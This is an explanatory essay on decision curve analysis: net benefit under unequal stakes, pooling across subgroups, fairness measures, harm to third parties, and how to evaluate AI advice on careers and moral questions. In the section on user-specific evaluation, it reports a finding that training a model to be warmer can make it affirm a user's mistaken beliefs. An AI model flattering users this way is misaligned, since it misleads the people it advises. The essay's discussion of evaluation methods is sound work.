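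The term usually subtracted from net benefit for the burden of a test can account for this, but only if the evaluator sets it separately for each group. A healthy person should accept up to 18 perfect scans to find one emergency (9/0.5), and a frail person up to 180. The evaluator therefore subtracts 1/18, or 55.6 per 1,000, for the healthy group and 1/180, or 5.6 per 1,000, for the frail group.

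Unequal stakes also matter when an evaluator pools results. Suppose an update to the system raises net benefit by the equivalent of 10 true positives among 1,000 healthy people and lowers it by the equivalent of 2 among 1,000 frail people. Pooled net benefit rises by the equivalent of 8 true positives, but the healthy people gain 90 days and the frail people lose 180.

### The objection and the nearest thing to a reply

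Flores and colleagues' objection to averaging net benefit also applies here, because a decision curve fixes the value of a true positive whatever the patient has at stake. They acknowledge that average regret needs its own assumptions, including that a missed case is equally bad at every threshold. Regret wouldn't distinguish the healthy person from the frail one either. No measure calculated only from thresholds and error counts could tell them apart, because those are the same for both.

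*Bayesian Decision Curve Analysis with bayesDCA* (2023) notes that if analysts fix the value of a true positive, they don't have to specify how good or bad each outcome is in absolute terms. Vickers and colleagues compared net benefit to the profit of a wine importer who buys in euros and sells in dollars, with w as the exchange rate.

*Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), is the nearest thing to a reply. Its coauthors include Van Calster and Steyerberg, who wrote the 2019 guide with Vickers. The paper doesn't mention Flores and colleagues, but it largely concedes their point about pooled results. It extends the wine analogy to an importer who loses $240,000 in March and makes $250,000 in June. The importer gains $10,000 overall, but if the price of gold rises from $92 to $108 a gram in between,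 the same results measured in gold are a loss of about 300 grams. The exchange rate makes income and spending comparable within each month, but a dollar in March may not be worth the same as a dollar in June.

The main example has two groups of equal size, in which half the people have a disease. The model's sensitivity is 90% in Group 1 and 98% in Group 2.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
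| Benefit of a needed intervention (quality-of-life points) | 60 | 45 | |
| Harm of a needless intervention | 4 | 3 | |
| Threshold | 6.25% | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| Model's lead over act-on-all, net benefit per 1,000 | −17.3 | +22.7 | +2.7 |
| Model's lead over act-on-all, quality-of-life points per person | −1.04 | +1.02 | −0.01 |

Pooled net benefit favours the model, but average quality of life is higher if everyone has the intervention. The difference is only a hundredth of a point on a 100-point scale, so the example shows that a reversal can happen but not that it is often serious. Reversals become more likely when the groups are similar in size and differ more in what is at stake.

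### What subgroup curves can settle

Wang and colleagues also explain that if a system has a higher net benefit than the alternative in every group, unequal stakes can't reverse the pooled result, as long as people in every group benefit from a needed action. An evaluator can check whether net benefit is higher in every group by drawing a curve for each one, without measuring anyone's stakes.

If the groups disagree, the evaluator can calculate how unequal the stakes would have to be to reverse the pooled result. For two groups, this critical ratio, which Wang and colleagues call the K-value, is

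K = (size of group that gains × its gain in net benefit) / (size of group that loses × its loss).

The pooled result is misleading if a true positive is worth more than K times as much in the group that loses. (This applies when the pooled result favours the system. If it favours the alternative, K is below 1 and the reversal happens when the ratio is smaller than K.)

They apply this to SCORE2, which predicts the ten-year risk of a first cardiovascular event, at a 3% threshold for starting cholesterol-lowering drugs. They use the share of events that the drugs prevent as the stakes.

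| | SCORE2, net benefit per 1,000 | Act-on-all | Difference | Share of events prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 58.9 | 60.5 | −1.6 | 28% |
| Women | 32.4 | 28.9 | +3.5 | 15% |
| Both | 45.6 | 44.7 | +0.9 | |

Here K is about 2.2 and the drugs are about 1.9 times as effective in men, so SCORE2 remains the slightly better policy overall. Weighted by the drugs' effectiveness, the men's loss is equivalent to 0.45 events per 1,000 and the women's gain to 0.52.

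A weakness of the example is that it uses the same threshold for both sexes. If side effects are equally bad for men and women, a drug that prevents fewer events in women should have a higher threshold for them. With a 3% threshold for men, the threshold for women would be about 5.5%, and the evaluator would need the women's counts at that threshold. Wang and colleagues present the case as an illustration and say they chose 3% because it makes the groups disagree. They also suspect that SCORE2 does worse than act-on-all in men because it is poorly calibrated for them. An evaluator who has the data should therefore recalibrate the system before considering K.

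Drawing many subgroup curves is risky because small groups give noisy results. Wang and colleagues report that Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg argued in *Decision curves, calibration, and subgroups* (2017) that evaluators should start with the whole population and require compelling evidence before reaching different conclusions for different groups. That advice is sensible for deciding whether a system works worse for, say, left-handed people, but it is less suitable where there is already good reason to expect different stakes or a history of worse care.

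### When one group pays for another's gain

Ordinary net benefit isn't designed for comparing how well off different groups are. Act-on-none scores zero in every group, although leaving everyone untreated does more harm where the disease is common. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, therefore add the burden of disease back in:

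subgroup net benefit = 1 − prevalence + λ × net benefit,

where λ is the share of the harm that treatment removes. A score of 1 means that the disease places no burden on the group, and 0 means that everyone has it and nobody receives treatment.

One study tested this on 477,558 people in UK Biobank, a large health study, using models to refer people at risk of type 2 diabetes to a lifestyle programme. With no referrals, white participants scored 9,801 per 10,000 and Asian participants 9,380. A model that included ethnicity raised these scores to 9,808 and 9,435, narrowing the gap from 421 to 373. Leaving ethnicity out lowered the Asian group's score by 32, because the model then underestimated their risk. Referring a random 5% of people also narrowed the gap, but it made both groups worse off, so a smaller gap alone does not show that a policy is fairer in any sense people would want.

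Both groups gained from the better model, but when supply is limited, helping one group means giving less to others. In the same paper, a second set of models selects people for lung cancer scans, with enough scanners for only 3% of the population. Lowering the threshold for people in the most deprived fifth of areas gives them more of the scans. Moving from the policy that is best overall to the one that is best for this group raises the group's score by 4.2 per 10,000 and lowers the overall score by 0.8. If the group is exactly a fifth of the population, everyone else's score falls by about 2.1 on average, so the others together lose about two units of benefit for each unit the deprived group gains.

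Subgroup curves can show that exchange rate, but not whether to accept it. Someone who wants the most health in total would refuse, while someone who gives priority to the worst off might gladly accept. The curves also can't determine whether a model should use ethnicity at all. They show how much the Asian group loses when the model leaves ethnicity out, but some researchers object that including it treats race as a biological fact, and that objection doesn't depend on the size of the loss.

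### Harm to people who didn't ask

Some of the harm from advice falls on people who never used the system. Suppose that every visit to a busy emergency department, needed or not, delays other patients, who together lose one day of good health. If the evaluator counts this loss, B for the healthy person in the earlier example falls from 9 days to 8 and H rises from 1 day to 2, so the threshold rises from 10% to 20%.

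The higher cutoff reduces visits from 345 to 165 per 1,000 users. Users lose 80 days of good health because the system misses more emergencies, while other patients gain 180. A decision curve that includes the harm to others shows net benefit rising from 10.0 to 22.5 per 1,000 at a threshold of 20%. But it doesn't show that users are worse off, and people who consult an adviser about their own pain may expect it to put them first. Evaluators should report the effects on users and on other people separately, and tell users if the cutoff takes other patients into account.

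This calculation still assumes that every visit does the same harm. A few extra patients may delay nobody on a quiet night but could delay treatment for a stroke on a crowded one. The harm of one more visit then depends on how many other people the system has already sent, so no fixed w is correct. The evaluator would need to simulate the department's queue.

### Disagreement about the outcome itself

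People who disagree may both accept a 10% threshold but apply it to different outcomes. One urologist might want a prostate biopsy to find any high-grade cancer, while another might want it to find only cancers that would shorten the man's life. Each outcome needs its own labels and net benefit curve, and labels for the second are much harder to obtain because treatment changes how long the man lives.

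The choice of outcome can matter as much as the choice of threshold. For people who consider both errors equally bad, the Dane County bail trial clearly favoured the commissioner deciding alone when the outcome was violent crime, but was inconclusive when the outcome was crime in general.

Some people don't want the supposed benefit. A man who would refuse treatment for prostate cancer gains nothing from a correct diagnosis, so B is zero and his threshold is 100%. If he would rather not know, B is negative and he has no threshold. A biopsy would be a mistake for him at any risk, so he should follow act-on-none. An evaluator who left him out of the range as unreasonable would treat a disagreement about what is good for him as an error about probabilities.

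### What the extensions require

Each extension of net benefit relaxes an assumption by asking for more information about values. With k possible actions and m possible outcomes, the number of independent values an evaluator needs is

(k − 1) × m − 1.

The evaluator has to value each action in each outcome, but only relative to a default action and in an arbitrary unit. With two actions and two outcomes, this requires one number, the threshold. Three actions and two outcomes require three numbers, which are two thresholds and the relative size of the two benefits. Four actions and three outcomes require eight.

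Researchers have developed methods for some of these cases. *Decision curve analysis for personalized treatment choice between multiple options* (Chalkou, Vickers and Pellegrini, 2022) extends decision curves to a choice of several treatments. *Generalised decision curve analysis for explicit comparison of treatment effects* (Hozo and Djulbegovic, 2023) includes each treatment's effects explicitly instead of leaving them inside the threshold. The second method makes disagreements about effectiveness easier to see, but it needs good evidence about how well every treatment works.

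The continuous net benefit, published in February 2026, covers a whole range of interventions or a population with many thresholds. It adds up the following quantity over all thresholds, with true positives (TP) and false positives (FP) as shares of all cases:

ω(t) × [TP(t)/t − FP(t)/(1 − t)], where ω = 1/(1/B + 1/H).

Because t is H/(B + H), each term in the formula simplifies to B × TP − H × FP, which is the actual gain at that threshold in the units of B and H. The weight, ω, is 0.9 for the healthy person with abdominal pain and 9 for the frail one, so it reflects the tenfold difference that the threshold does not show. When thresholds vary between people, the evaluator also multiplies each term by the share of people who hold that threshold.

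Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues tried the measure on four ways of predicting cardiovascular disease in the Framingham Heart Study. For lifestyle advice and monitoring, they discussed the weights with a clinician and chose a curve that rises steeply towards a 10% risk. The best model scored 8.3 true positives per 100 people, and the simplest policy, based on whether a patient had any of four risk markers, scored 7.3. With equal weights from 5% to 10%, the scores were 8.5 and 7.5, and the order of the four didn't change. The weights made little difference because the same models did well throughout the range.

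They suggest asking clinicians where treatment benefits and harms are both large, and sketching the weights from their answers. If nobody can do that even roughly, the result has no clinical meaning. They also say the measure should never replace the decision curve. The measure assumes that a person's threshold is unrelated to how well the model predicts their risk. This assumption could fail if, for example, people with liver disease need a higher risk to justify statins and the model is less accurate for them.

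Multi-attribute utility is the most flexible of these methods and can represent almost any difference discussed so far. The evaluator scores each possible result on several attributes, such as survival, pain, cost and time with family, then combines the scores using weights that reflect each attribute's importance to the person. But the evaluator has to obtain those weights, and simply adding the weighted scores assumes that a gain in one attribute can always make up for a loss in another. Vickers and colleagues consider even ordinary decision analysis too unwieldy for regular statistical work. *A Comparison of Decision Curve Analysis with Traditional Decision Analysis* reports an expected utility of 0.9161 for giving every man a prostate biopsy and 0.8529 for giving none. A reader can't interpret these figures without going back to the utilities used to calculate them.

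### Advice with no agreed outcome

For some questions, no extension of net benefit will help. Suppose a teacher asks an AI system whether to retrain as a nurse. To count true and false positives, an evaluator would have to know which teachers ought to retrain. Income five years later is easy to measure, but the teacher may want to leave for reasons other than money, and a new career can change what a person values. If the teacher retrains, nobody can observe how they would have felt had they stayed.

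Another problem with relationship advice is that it affects a partner who isn't part of the conversation. On moral questions, such as whether to report a friend for cheating, people may agree about every consequence and still disagree about what is right. An evaluator could ask a panel to label the "correct" answers and then draw a decision curve, but the curve would measure only agreement with the panel.

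Parts of these conversations can still have a clear outcome. If a system estimates people's chances of finding a nursing job within a year, an evaluator can check whether those estimates are well calibrated. If someone asking about a relationship describes threats from their partner, the system must decide whether to recommend specialist help. That decision has its own threshold, and missing the danger is a recognisable error.

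One option for value differences that a threshold cannot express is a rubric, a list of criteria for awarding points. Suppose a rubric for career advice gives 4 points for asking about savings and dependants, 3 for accurate facts about training, 2 for mentioning risks and 1 for taking the person's reasons for leaving seriously. A system that talked every teacher out of leaving could score 9 out of 10. The weights depend on a judgement about how much caution matters, just as scoring by accuracy depends on a judgement about how much different errors matter. Evaluators should therefore publish the score for each criterion and have people with different outlooks write the list. Rubrics work best for faults that almost everyone recognises, such as invented qualifications or an ignored threat of violence, but they grade the reply rather than its effects. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a review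 of 445 benchmarks that found many used tasks that don't represent the ability they claim to measure, and a rubric can easily have the same defect.

User-specific evaluation lets each person judge advice by their own priorities. Participants could state what matters most to them, then compare replies from two systems without knowing which is which. A teacher who wants security and one who wants more meaningful work could then prefer different systems without either being wrong. The main danger is that people reward replies that agree with them. Sivanathan and colleagues report that training a model to be warmer can make it more likely to affirm a user's mistaken belief, especially when the user is distressed. Participants also can't notice when a reply leaves out an option they have never heard of. Asking them again six months later would reduce the appeal of flattery, though by then they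 may be defending the choice they made.

In an outcome study, researchers could randomly offer some people access to the system and follow everyone for a year or more. They would choose several outcomes in advance, such as employment, income, life satisfaction and whether participants would make the same decision again, and report each separately. Of the three methods, only this one can show whether advice changes people's lives. It needs many participants, because most won't change career whatever the system recommends. If income rises and life satisfaction falls, readers still have to decide which matters more.

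No follow-up could show whether reporting the friend was right. But evaluators can ask people on each side of a moral question whether the system described their view fairly and raised the considerations they think are important. People who disagree about the answer can still agree that a reply left out one side of the argument.
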